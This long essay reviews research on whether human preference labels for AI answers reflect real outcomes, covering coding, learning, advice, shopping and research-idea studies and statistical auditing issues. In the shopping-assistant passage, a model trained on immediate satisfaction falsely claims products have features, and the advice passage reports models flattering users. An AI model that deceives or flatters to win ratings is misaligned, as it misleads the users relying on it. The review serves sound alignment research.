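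Across maths and trivia, users agreed with the label on 53.8% of pairs, with a margin of error of about six points. If the label is right 70% of the time, the best estimate of true agreement is 60%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 74%. True agreement of 80% would fit the data only if the label were right less than about two thirds of the time. Errors in the label therefore probably make users look worse at choosing than they are, but are unlikely to make them look much worse.

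The formula is a rough correction, because label errors are most common when the two plans are about equally good. Those pairs are probably hard for users too, and they matter least. Analyzing only the pairs with a large measured difference would be more informative but would leave far fewer pairs.

The paper reports several reliability checks, but none of them measures r. The researchers fitted their model in five separate runs, and all five agreed on which plan in each pair was more helpful. The runs used the same attempts by the same people, so their agreement shows that the calculation is stable, but not that new users would produce the same ranking. The researchers also reached the same conclusion when they defined helpfulness by accuracy alone, by time alone or by simple averages, but they used the same attempts for these checks too.

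In another check, the researchers fitted the model to the first 80% of each user's attempts and predicted the rest. It predicted accuracy nearly as well as before but was much worse at predicting time. A model can predict accuracy well from differences in users' skill, even if it can't predict which of two plans is better. The researchers also note that the better plans in each pair had clearly higher accuracy than the worse ones. But they sorted the plans by their observed results, which would produce a gap even if the differences were random. Because the data are public, anyone could run a more useful test by splitting the users into two halves and checking how often the same plan does better in both.

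The paper's strongest evidence comes from comparing users who received the plan they wanted with users who didn't, which doesn't require ranking the plans. Plans were assigned at random, so if people could tell which plan would help them, those who got their choice should have done better. For the most part, they were no more accurate and no faster. Noise in individual attempts matters much less here because the comparison averages over many attempts. The comparison also answers the objection that people might choose well for themselves while disagreeing with the majority.

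This test has limits too. The expected advantage of getting the preferred plan is (2a − 1)·d, where a is how often users choose the better plan and d is the average difference in success between the better and worse plans. If d is ten percentage points, the advantage is six points when users choose correctly 80% of the time, but only two when they choose correctly 60% of the time. Even if all 4,388 attempts went into the comparison, the margin of error would be around four points in each subject, so the test could easily miss a two-point advantage. It would also show little or no advantage if the two plans in most pairs were about equally good, which is quite possible because the researchers had checked the quality of every plan before using it. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, people usually failed because they carried out a correct step badly, for example by counting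 six letters in "Jessica".

Balepur and colleagues' data support the conclusion that people are poor at recognising the more helpful of two reasonable plans before trying either. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for its plans. Participants also had little incentive to choose carefully, since their choice didn't affect which plan they got. Telling a good plan from a bad one would be easier, and many of the comparisons used to train reward models are of that kind.

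### Programmers and the code they accept

Programmers can test an AI system's suggestions as they work, so their preferences might be more accurate. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help. The rest had either autocomplete, which suggests code as the person types, or a chat window beside the editor. The models were GPT-3.5 and two versions of CodeLlama, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. A later group used GPT-4o in the chat window.

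The study measured preferences as companies often do, by counting how many suggestions programmers accepted and how often they copied code from the chat. It measured outcomes by the time per task and the number of tasks completed. The table gives the results for the three models tested in both forms.

| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages with code copied |
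|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% |

Programmers without AI help took 400 seconds per task on average. None of the models clearly changed how many tasks people completed.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't match performance, but one uncertain reversal among three models is not much evidence that the two are unrelated. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures. The reversal is between the two CodeLlama models. The larger one seemed to save programmers more time, but they rated it as less helpful and accepted and copied less of its code. The differences in acceptance (p = 0.19) and copying could easily be chance. The evidence that the larger model saved time is better, at least for chat, where programmers using it were 22.8% faster than those using the smaller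 one, with an interval from 2.8% to 38.7%.

The programmers' comments suggest why they disliked the larger CodeLlama. In autocomplete, they complained in 54% of their responses about it that suggestions ignored the context, compared with about 30% for each of the other models. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models, and several people mentioned the wait. The delay didn't measurably slow their work. If the same pattern appeared in a larger sample, delay would be a good candidate for a feature that raters overweight, although people may reasonably dislike waiting even when it doesn't slow them down.

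Another measure of preference, whether programmers kept the suggestions they accepted, matched the outcomes better. The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama stayed in more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, and the task times showed the same pattern. Programmers often accept a suggestion only to read it properly and then delete it, so their decision to keep one reflects a closer reading.

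GPT-4o users gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, 6.9 out of 10 compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5 in chat, but they finished tasks in about the same time. Participants were not randomly assigned to GPT-4o, since that group took part later. Each programmer also used only one model and never compared two answers to the same request, so the study doesn't show whether an individual would choose the better of two suggestions.

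### Memory aids that students like

People find it harder to judge how well they are learning than how well a coding task is going. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), an earlier study from Balepur's group, tested whether students know which memory aids will help them. The aids link a difficult word to a simpler one that sounds similar. To remember "benevolent", a student might think of "benefit" and picture a kind boss who gives employees benefits. A fine-tuned Llama 2 70B wrote two aids for each word, and 45 students used them in a flashcard app over three months.

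When students got a word wrong, the app showed them one of the two aids and asked them to rate it from 1 to 5. The word then stayed in the pack until they typed the definition correctly, and the number of turns this took was the measure of learning. When students got a word right, the app showed them both aids and asked which would help them learn better.

| Comparison | Agreement | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
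| Direct choice and average rating | 67.5% | 80 |
| Average rating and faster learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Direct choice and faster learning | 40.7% | 59 |

These figures look worse than those from Planorama, but they are much less certain. The study averaged 3.57 labels per pair, so each learning comparison probably rests on about two students per aid. If such a comparison is right 60% of the time, perfect agreement would appear as 60%. The figure for ratings, with a margin of error of about 11 points, is then consistent with anything from no relationship to a perfect one. The figure for direct choices is low enough to rule out perfect agreement, but not a true agreement of 60%.

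The study also compared each student's rating of an aid with the number of turns that student needed, and found almost no correlation (−0.06). Here too the test is weak, because some words are harder than others. A student may love an aid and still need four turns because the word is difficult, or need only one turn with a mediocre aid because the word is easy. The direct choices are also flawed because students made them just after answering correctly, so they were guessing what would help someone who didn't know the word. Finally, the study measured recall within the same session, which may be a poor guide to what students remember on the day of the exam.

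### Satisfaction before and after a purchase

None of these studies involved an AI system that deliberately deceived people. Training can make matters worse if raters can't check a claim until after they act on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a shopping assistant that can see the price and features of three products. The customer must ask the assistant about them, then buys one or leaves, and rates the service.

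Liang and colleagues score how well the customer did. A customer who leaves without buying scores 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. For example, if two suitable televisions cost $800 and $1,000, a customer who buys the $1,000 one scores 0.8.

Llama 2 7B was trained on preferences that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, before learning anything about the product. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's real score fell until it was negative. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had it, although none did. A customer who buys one of these televisions scores −1 even if pleased, which is worse than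 the 0 for a customer who hears the truth and leaves disappointed. When the simulated customer learned about the product before giving feedback, satisfaction and the real score rose together. Tests with Llama 3 8B on restaurant recommendations and course advice produced the same pattern.

The customers in these experiments were not people. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, made the decisions and gave the ratings, so the results show how such a failure can arise but not how often human customers fall for it. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with human participants, who were more satisfied and made better purchases with the assistant trained on feedback given after the outcome. (Whether such training is a practical remedy is a matter for later.)

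A claim that a television has 8K resolution is relevant, and a customer who can't check it has good reason to prefer it to vague advice, so it would be misleading to say that these customers overweight optimism. Training makes this preference harmful. At first, an assistant that says a television has 8K resolution may usually be right. Once training rewards the claim whether or not it is true, the claim stops being informative, but customers still respond to it. An audit that used outcomes from the original assistant would miss this problem.

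### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI system tells such people they did nothing wrong. They first gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

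Two experiments then tested the effect of such answers. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read an answer that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that was randomly assigned to be flattering or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

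| Effect of the flattering model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. These results don't depend on deciding which of two individual answers is better, so they avoid the noise that affects Planorama. The effects are averages over hundreds of people, and their intervals exclude zero by a wide margin.

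For the real conflicts, quality ratings were 0.46 points higher for the flattering model than for the other one. The width of the confidence interval implies that ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points between people. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a random person who talked to the flattering model would give a higher rating than a random person who talked to the other one. That lean is modest, but three times as large as in the earlier example of tired and distressed raters, where optimisation could multiply the odds of the favoured answer several times over.

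The evidence that the flattering model led to worse outcomes is weaker than the evidence that people preferred it. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do just after the conversation, but did not check whether they apologised. It is also debatable whether less willingness to make amends is always a bad result. There was a consensus that the person was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but for the real ones the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations and heard only one side. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, or may have wanted comfort more than advice. Still, an exploratory analysis gives some reason for concern, because the flattering model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or take their point of view into account.

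*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) suggests that asking raters to think about the long term would change their rankings little. In its first study, 178 people ranked advice from six sources, both by immediate preference and by how much they expected it to help them in the longer run. An ordinary AI assistant won 65.4% of its comparisons on immediate preference and 66.7% on expected long-term help. Three models trained to imitate other advice won between 32% and 37% on immediate preference and between 34% and 38% on expected long-term help. A second study, with 159 people and four sources, also found only small differences between the two rankings.

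The close agreement here is between two opinions. The advice people liked may have been better for them, in which case the labels need no correction. Or people may have judged how the advice would serve them later by how it felt at the time. We can't tell which without following up with them.

### Weeks in a laboratory, months on a research idea

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that followed laboratory novices for several weeks and compared a group that could use AI models with a group that had only the internet. The models were newer than those in most of the other studies. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI models became less convinced that the models helped them, while the people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration,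 so the change in opinion probably wasn't a reaction to the work in general.

The AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups asked for the right materials about equally often. People can notice speed on the first day, but they may not notice an error in an order until an experiment fails. This would explain why opinions of AI help fell with experience. It also suggests that people can correct a favourable first impression if they experience the consequences, which paid annotators rarely do. However, the trial measured general beliefs about AI help, not whether people would pick the better of two answers.

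The study with the longest delay between judgement and outcome is about research ideas. In earlier work, Si and his collaborators had asked experts to rate ideas for projects on language models, some by human researchers and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts preferred the AI system's ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the ideas in practice. They recruited 43 researchers, let them choose a topic, and randomly assigned each an idea without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the project and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing the source.

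| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone carried out the projects, the AI ideas led by more than a point on expected effectiveness. Afterwards they trailed by more than half a point. The human ideas' scores mostly held, although their overall score also fell. The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' on all four measures, and these differences are statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead is not significant if we count each project once instead of counting every review separately. So the study gives good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that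 the human ideas were better.

Si and colleagues also checked whether ideas that scored higher beforehand tended to score higher afterwards. Within each group, the correlations for the overall score were close to zero (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones). The correlation for excitement among AI ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so it is weak evidence that the most exciting proposals made the worst projects. The group averages are much more reliable than these correlations, for the same reason that Planorama's comparison of preferred and unwanted plans is more reliable than its ranking of individual pairs.

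The final scores are opinions too, although the reviewers could see whether the method had worked. Some of the change may come from reviewers looking for different things in proposals and finished papers. They often assumed that a proposal's experiments would succeed, but criticised finished papers for missing comparisons, weak experiments and high costs. That alone should lower the scores of both groups, so it doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost more.

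A more likely explanation is that the AI system proposed impressive work without accounting for who would do it. One of its ideas called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer called a potential "major contribution". The researcher who carried out the project replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized that change. Researchers made the same kind of substitution in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the human ones. But the gap remained when those six were left out, so ambitious evaluation plans can explain only part of why reviewers overrated the AI ideas.

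## Does a gap between choices and outcomes prove the rater wrong?

In the spreadsheet example, raters gave confidence sixteen times the weight, relative to accuracy, that outcomes justified. An auditor might conclude that a confident tone had fooled them. That conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The raters were trying to choose the answer that leads to this outcome.
2. They had the same information about the answers as the outcome model.
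3. The outcome model is unbiased, and both models use equally good measurements of the features.
4. The labels express judgements that the raters would make again.

Each premise can be false without any obvious sign in the weights. We assume for now that the auditor measured the outcome correctly, since errors in that measurement raise separate problems.

### What else raters may want

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to close his late mother's bank account. Two answers list the same correct steps, but one begins with a sentence of condolence. If the outcome is whether he closes the account, condolence has an outcome weight of zero. Raters who prefer the kinder answer give condolence a positive choice weight, so they overweight it by the audit's measure. They aren't mistaken, because kindness is an omitted aim, something raters rightly value that the chosen outcome doesn't measure.

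If any feature could count as an aim that the outcome measure omits, no audit could find an error, as Rambachan showed for judges. Before fitting the models, the auditor should therefore decide which features raters may value for their own sake. Courtesy is one such feature, but a confident tone is harder to justify, because few people would like a wrong formula more for sounding certain.

One way to test this is to give raters different instructions. Half choose the answer they would rather receive, and the other half choose the one more likely to get the account closed, with a bonus for being right. If the weight on condolence disappears in the second group, it reflected what raters wanted from an answer. If it remains, raters may believe that kind answers are also more competent, and the outcome data can show whether that is true.

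The auditor can also repeat the analysis with other outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this for judges who can overrule a risk algorithm. It finds similar results whether the outcome is missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes alone, or a combination weighted by social cost. For the bank account, the auditor might use how long the man needed, or whether he felt the assistant had treated him with respect. If a feature looks overweighted under every plausible outcome, it is hard to defend as an aim.

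It helps to express such a preference as the drop in the chance of success that raters would accept for it. Suppose a choice model puts a weight of 4 on an answer's chance of solving the problem and a weight of 0.2 on condolence. Raters would then accept a chance of success five percentage points lower (0.2/4) in return for the condolence. Whether that is too much is a question of values, but the auditor can ask the raters directly.

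Raters may also understand their task differently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may apply their reading consistently, so asking the same questions twice won't expose the disagreement. Interviews would, and comparing how different groups of raters respond to the same features might too.

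### What raters notice and the features omit

A rater comparing two spreadsheet answers might notice that one formula uses the user's own column names, a detail that neither of the auditor's features captures. If she picks that answer and the outcome model predicts a better result for the other, she may well be right.

A rater can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks, so comparing their accuracy won't settle whether she does. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. An algorithm has the exact value of X but no data on U. An expert observes both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be more accurate overall, even though the expert knows something about U that no algorithm trained on X could learn.

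Alur and colleagues' test finds pairs of cases with identical recorded features and swaps the expert's two decisions. If the expert uses no useful information beyond those features, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had admitted to hospital or sent home. An adverse outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

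The doctors were less accurate overall than a standard risk score based on nine facts about the patient, but they could distinguish between some patients whom the score could not. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, against 60% for a rule that admits everyone with a score above 1, and both caught nearly all the adverse outcomes. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, there were 44 in which doctors had admitted only one patient and only one had an adverse outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

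Admission may explain some of this agreement, because a patient must be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes. An audit of preference labels can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the answers to new users. The auditor takes pairs of answers that the outcome model scores equally and counts how often the rater chose the one that worked. If raters had no information beyond what the model uses, they would be right half the time. About 200 usable pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%.

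Raters who pass this test may still overweight confidence, because someone can spot the right column names and also be swayed by tone. Extra information that a rater uses well shouldn't produce a gap in the weights. It will raise her opinion of some confident answers and lower her opinion of others, so her expectations, averaged over all answers with the same features, should match the outcome model's predictions. Extra information can therefore justify an individual choice that departs from the model, but it is a much weaker justification for a general lean towards confidence, unless raters have far more of it about some kinds of pair than others.

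The effect of overruling an algorithm also varies from judge to judge. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that strictness or leniency alone would not affect a judge's measured skill. On average, overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overruled the algorithm at random, but 10% outperformed the algorithm.

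Those 10% also outperformed a model that predicted their own decisions from the recorded facts, which suggests that they used unrecorded facts well. The weaker judges did worse than the equivalent model. They also reacted to irrelevant events, jailing more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. An auditor with several hundred labels from each rater could make the same comparison, and might find a few raters whose departures from the model deserve more trust than the average suggests.

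### Outcomes seen only for the chosen answer

Random assignment costs money, whereas a company already has logs of users choosing between two answers and then using the one they chose. The logs record whether the chosen answer worked, but not whether the other would have. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same problem with jailed defendants, because they couldn't observe what those defendants would have done if released. Seeing outcomes only for the chosen option can make good choices look biased.

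Suppose the chance that a spreadsheet answer works depends on its tone and on whether it fits the user's sheet:

| | Fits the sheet | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 80% | 55% |
| Hedged answer | 70% | 45% |

Half of the confident answers fit, and so do half of the hedged ones. Each user sees one of each, can tell whether each one fits, and always picks the one with the better chance. The user therefore picks the hedged answer only when it fits and the confident one doesn't, which happens in a quarter of pairs.

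In the logs, the confident answers that people used worked 72% of the time and the hedged ones 70%. Every user made the best available choice, but an auditor would conclude that they overweight confidence, because they chose the confident answer 75% of the time and tone seems to make almost no difference. If the company had assigned the answers at random, confident ones would have worked 67.5% of the time and hedged ones 57.5%. Most of that 10-point advantage doesn't show up in the logs because people used a hedged answer only when it was unusually good.

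The company could assign the answer at random for only a small share of requests, with users' consent, and leave out requests where a bad answer could do serious harm.

Where that is impossible, the auditor can sometimes use differences between the people who choose. Angelova and colleagues looked at defendants below a given risk score and related each judge's release rate to the misconduct among those the judge released. They then extended this trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released everyone in the group. The method works because defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance. But users bring their own questions, so a user who accepts most answers may have easier problems than one who accepts few.

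### Features measured badly

Noisy accuracy scores can also make raters look wrong. The noise shifts some of accuracy's weight to confidence, so if one dataset has noisier scores than the other, a gap can appear where none exists.

Suppose raters weigh everything correctly, so the true weights are 0.1 for confidence and 1.2 for accuracy in both the choice and outcome models, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. An expert scores accuracy perfectly in the outcome data. To save money, the auditor uses an automatic scorer for accuracy in the preference data, and half the variation in its scores is noise. The estimated ratio of the confidence weight to the accuracy weight is still 0.08 in the outcome model but rises to 0.86 in the choice model, so the raters wrongly appear to overweight confidence by a factor of about ten.

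The auditor should check how reliable each measurement is before interpreting the weights. For automatic measures of emotional style in AI answers, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing a fifth of the measurements with reference annotations and dropping any continuous measure with an intraclass correlation of 0.7 or less (1 means the two sets of scores are identical). That may be adequate for describing style, but this audit needs a stricter standard. If 30% of the variation in the automatic accuracy scores were noise, the raters in the example would still appear to overweight confidence by a factor of five.

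If it is too late to use the same scorer for both datasets, the auditor can have some of the answers independently scored a second time to estimate the noise, then correct the weights for it. Repeated scoring can't reveal a bias that both rounds share, such as an automatic scorer mistaking certainty for accuracy each time. If the auditor used such a scorer only for the preference data, the error would be in the opposite direction, because the accuracy scores would partly measure confident tone and raters would seem to care about confidence less than they do.

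### Labels that change when the question is repeated

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens when people rate AI systems. They distinguish non-attitudes, where people have no preference to record, from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They also allow for faults in measurement and for genuine preferences, some of which are still unsettled.

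The paper examines two datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM, where people score AI answers, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is. It uses text embeddings to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counts a pair as inconsistent if the scores differ by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%). The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 PRISM pairs, which is puzzling. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 on average.

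Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the same person had scored the same exchange more than once. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

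These proportions describe 44 cases selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. The paper reports that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, but it defines a non-attitude partly by whether the content gives any basis for a preference.

PluriHarms tested sensitivity to wording with three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Three pairs are a narrow basis for a general rate, but a difference that large is hard to explain as a considered judgement.

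Neither dataset tests preference labels directly. A person might score an answer 50 on Monday and 80 on Friday but prefer it to its rival on both days. Even a changed choice doesn't prove that the person has no preference. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time will make the same choice twice only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If the auditor keeps only the labels that agree, A wins 90% of them, which exaggerates a mild preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, this filtering doubles every choice weight and leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged.

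Removing inconsistent raters has less predictable effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent PluriHarms raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases judgements towards permissiveness. A simpler possibility is that the filter selects severe raters rather than thoughtful ones, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves reward models.

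Unstable ratings matter most to an audit when they consistently favour a particular feature. Purely random ratings shrink all the weights together, but raters with no real preference may break ties by tone or length. This does no harm if the answers are equally good. The auditor can repeat some pairs days later, with the order reversed and the request worded slightly differently, and check whether raters still favour confidence when one answer is clearly more useful.

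A lean can also be stable only because the raters' working conditions are stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain might come to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and delay practical advice. If working conditions stay the same, repeating the question would produce the same label, so the test has to vary the conditions. Raters who share conditions would also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

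This is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the researchers have collected no data from raters. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters prefer validation more as they see more distressing material, would require companies' private records. They propose a pilot study comparing three versions of one open model on 200 prompts, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style work.

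### False belief or different aim?

Two raters can want the same thing and still choose differently because they believe different things. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Both raters want a quick journey without a crash, but one who thinks the car will drive perfectly after training prefers the cliff road, while one who doubts it prefers the inland road.

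Standard models of preference ignore such beliefs or assume that the trained system will behave optimally. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the chance that a rater prefers one piece of behaviour to another depends on how good each action would be if the system then behaved as the rater expects. They simulated an agent that crossed a grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. When 30% of its moves were random, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to a higher average score than labels from one who expected no random moves (−3.70 against −4.07). When 10% were random, the overoptimistic rater's labels led to the higher score (3.11 against 1.47), so the rater with the most accurate belief doesn't always give the most useful labels.

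They also tested human participants, who watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no video. The analysis used 138 of 259 participants and only their most confident responses, which is a weakness if the videos also affected confidence. Watching a crash might also make people care more about safety, in which case the video changed their aims as well as their beliefs.

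The beliefs in this experiment concern what a system can do, but the same distinction applies to whether an answer is true. In simplified form, the weight on confidence is

choice weight = value of a correct answer × believed link between confidence and correctness + liking for confidence itself

Suppose raters' choices imply a weight of 0.8 on confidence. One group might value correctness at 4, believe the link between confidence and correctness is 0.2, and have no liking for confidence itself, which gives 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Another group might see no link but enjoy a confident tone enough to produce the same labels. If the true link is weaker than 0.2, the first group gives confidence too much weight because of a false belief. The second group is also mistaken if there is any link, but that mistake doesn't cause its preference for confident answers.

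The auditor can separate belief from liking by telling raters which answers are correct and asking them to choose again. If the weight on confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.1, most of it came from a belief that confident answers are more likely to be correct. If it hardly moves, raters like the tone. Liang and colleagues use the same idea in the theory behind their shopping experiments. They compare two estimates of how well a customer will do, one based on what the customer believes after talking to the assistant and the other on a separate model of the world. Both estimates use the same preferences, so any difference between them comes from belief.

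What the rater learns in such a test matters. Someone who learns only about the television she bought will discover that it lacks 8K resolution, but not that a cheaper one would have served her just as well. Good advice can also lead to a bad result through bad luck, and raters may mark the answer down for it. Where someone can establish whether each answer was correct, telling the raters avoids both problems.

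### How far should an auditor defer to raters?

The strongest argument for deferring to raters is that they see the whole answer and know what they want, whereas an audit reduces both to a few numbers. In the bleeding study, a simple score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but they had useful information that would have been lost if the score had replaced their judgement. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) also note in *The Inversion Problem* that automatic responses sometimes beat deliberate ones when the environment is predictable and people have had practice. And a user who will live with the result is entitled to prefer a kinder answer that is somewhat less likely to work. These points support much more deference to users who judge answers to their own questions than to paid annotators, who don't have the problem themselves and seldom learn whether the answer solved it.

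The strongest argument against deferring to a rater's label is that it may not express what the rater wants or knows. *The Inversion Problem* describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that orders food according to what its owner eats. She can't resist Doritos, so the pantry orders larger and larger bags, and she eats more than she wants to. Following her behaviour means ignoring her decision to keep only a few small bags in the house. Experts' labels can also misrepresent what they know, though for different reasons. The paper cites evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, and an algorithm trained on their diagnoses would learn those errors along with their expertise. A tired radiologist would not want her errors preserved out of respect for her judgement.

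The argument against deferring to raters is more convincing on questions of fact. Raters have no special authority over whether a formula works, and an auditor can test the claim that they know something the auditor doesn't. But they do have authority over how much they value kindness, brevity or certainty. An auditor should therefore correct raters' factual mistakes before questioning their preferences. If people who know that the confidently stated formula fails still choose it for their own use, the auditor has probably misunderstood what they wanted it for.

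## How far can a proxy for the outcome be trusted?

The spreadsheet audit counted a success when a user finished the task within ten minutes. But a user can finish quickly with a wrong formula, and nobody may notice until the quarterly figures don't add up. The company wants a sheet that is still correct weeks later, which is slow and expensive to check. Speed is only an outcome proxy, as are the thumbs-ups and return visits that auditors often have to settle for. If confidence affects the proxy and the real benefit differently, the audit will misjudge the raters, however carefully the auditor fits the models.

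### When one measurement can replace another

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because it can take years to learn whether a treatment prevents strokes or deaths. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure, which changes within weeks. Ross Prentice set out the best-known test of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome any better:

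P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For an auditor, the features of an answer take the place of the treatment. Suppose a thumbs-up meets Prentice's criterion as a stand-in for a correct sheet. Let b be the share of users with a correct sheet among those who gave a thumbs-up, and a the share among those who didn't. Then

P(correct sheet | features) = a + (b − a) × P(thumbs-up | features)

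Every feature's effect on correctness is the same fraction of its effect on thumbs-ups, so the relative importance of confidence and accuracy is the same for correctness as for thumbs-ups. This is enough to compare the ratios, even if the proxy is weak, say with a at 50% and b at 55%.

A strong correlation between proxy and outcome, on the other hand, guarantees nothing. Here are some invented figures for two versions of the assistant:

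| Tone | Users who give a thumbs-up | Correct sheet after a thumbs-up | Correct sheet without one | Correct sheet overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Confident | 70% | 60% | 30% | 51% |

With either tone, users who give a thumbs-up are twice as likely as other users to end up with a correct sheet. The confident tone raises the share of thumbs-ups by 20 points but lowers the share of correct sheets by nine points, perhaps because users who trust the answer stop checking it. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox.

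Tyler VanderWeele showed in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) that the surrogate paradox must have at least one of three causes. The treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, as when a confident tone discourages users from checking an answer. A third factor, such as the user's skill, may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate for some people while the surrogate affects the outcome for different people.

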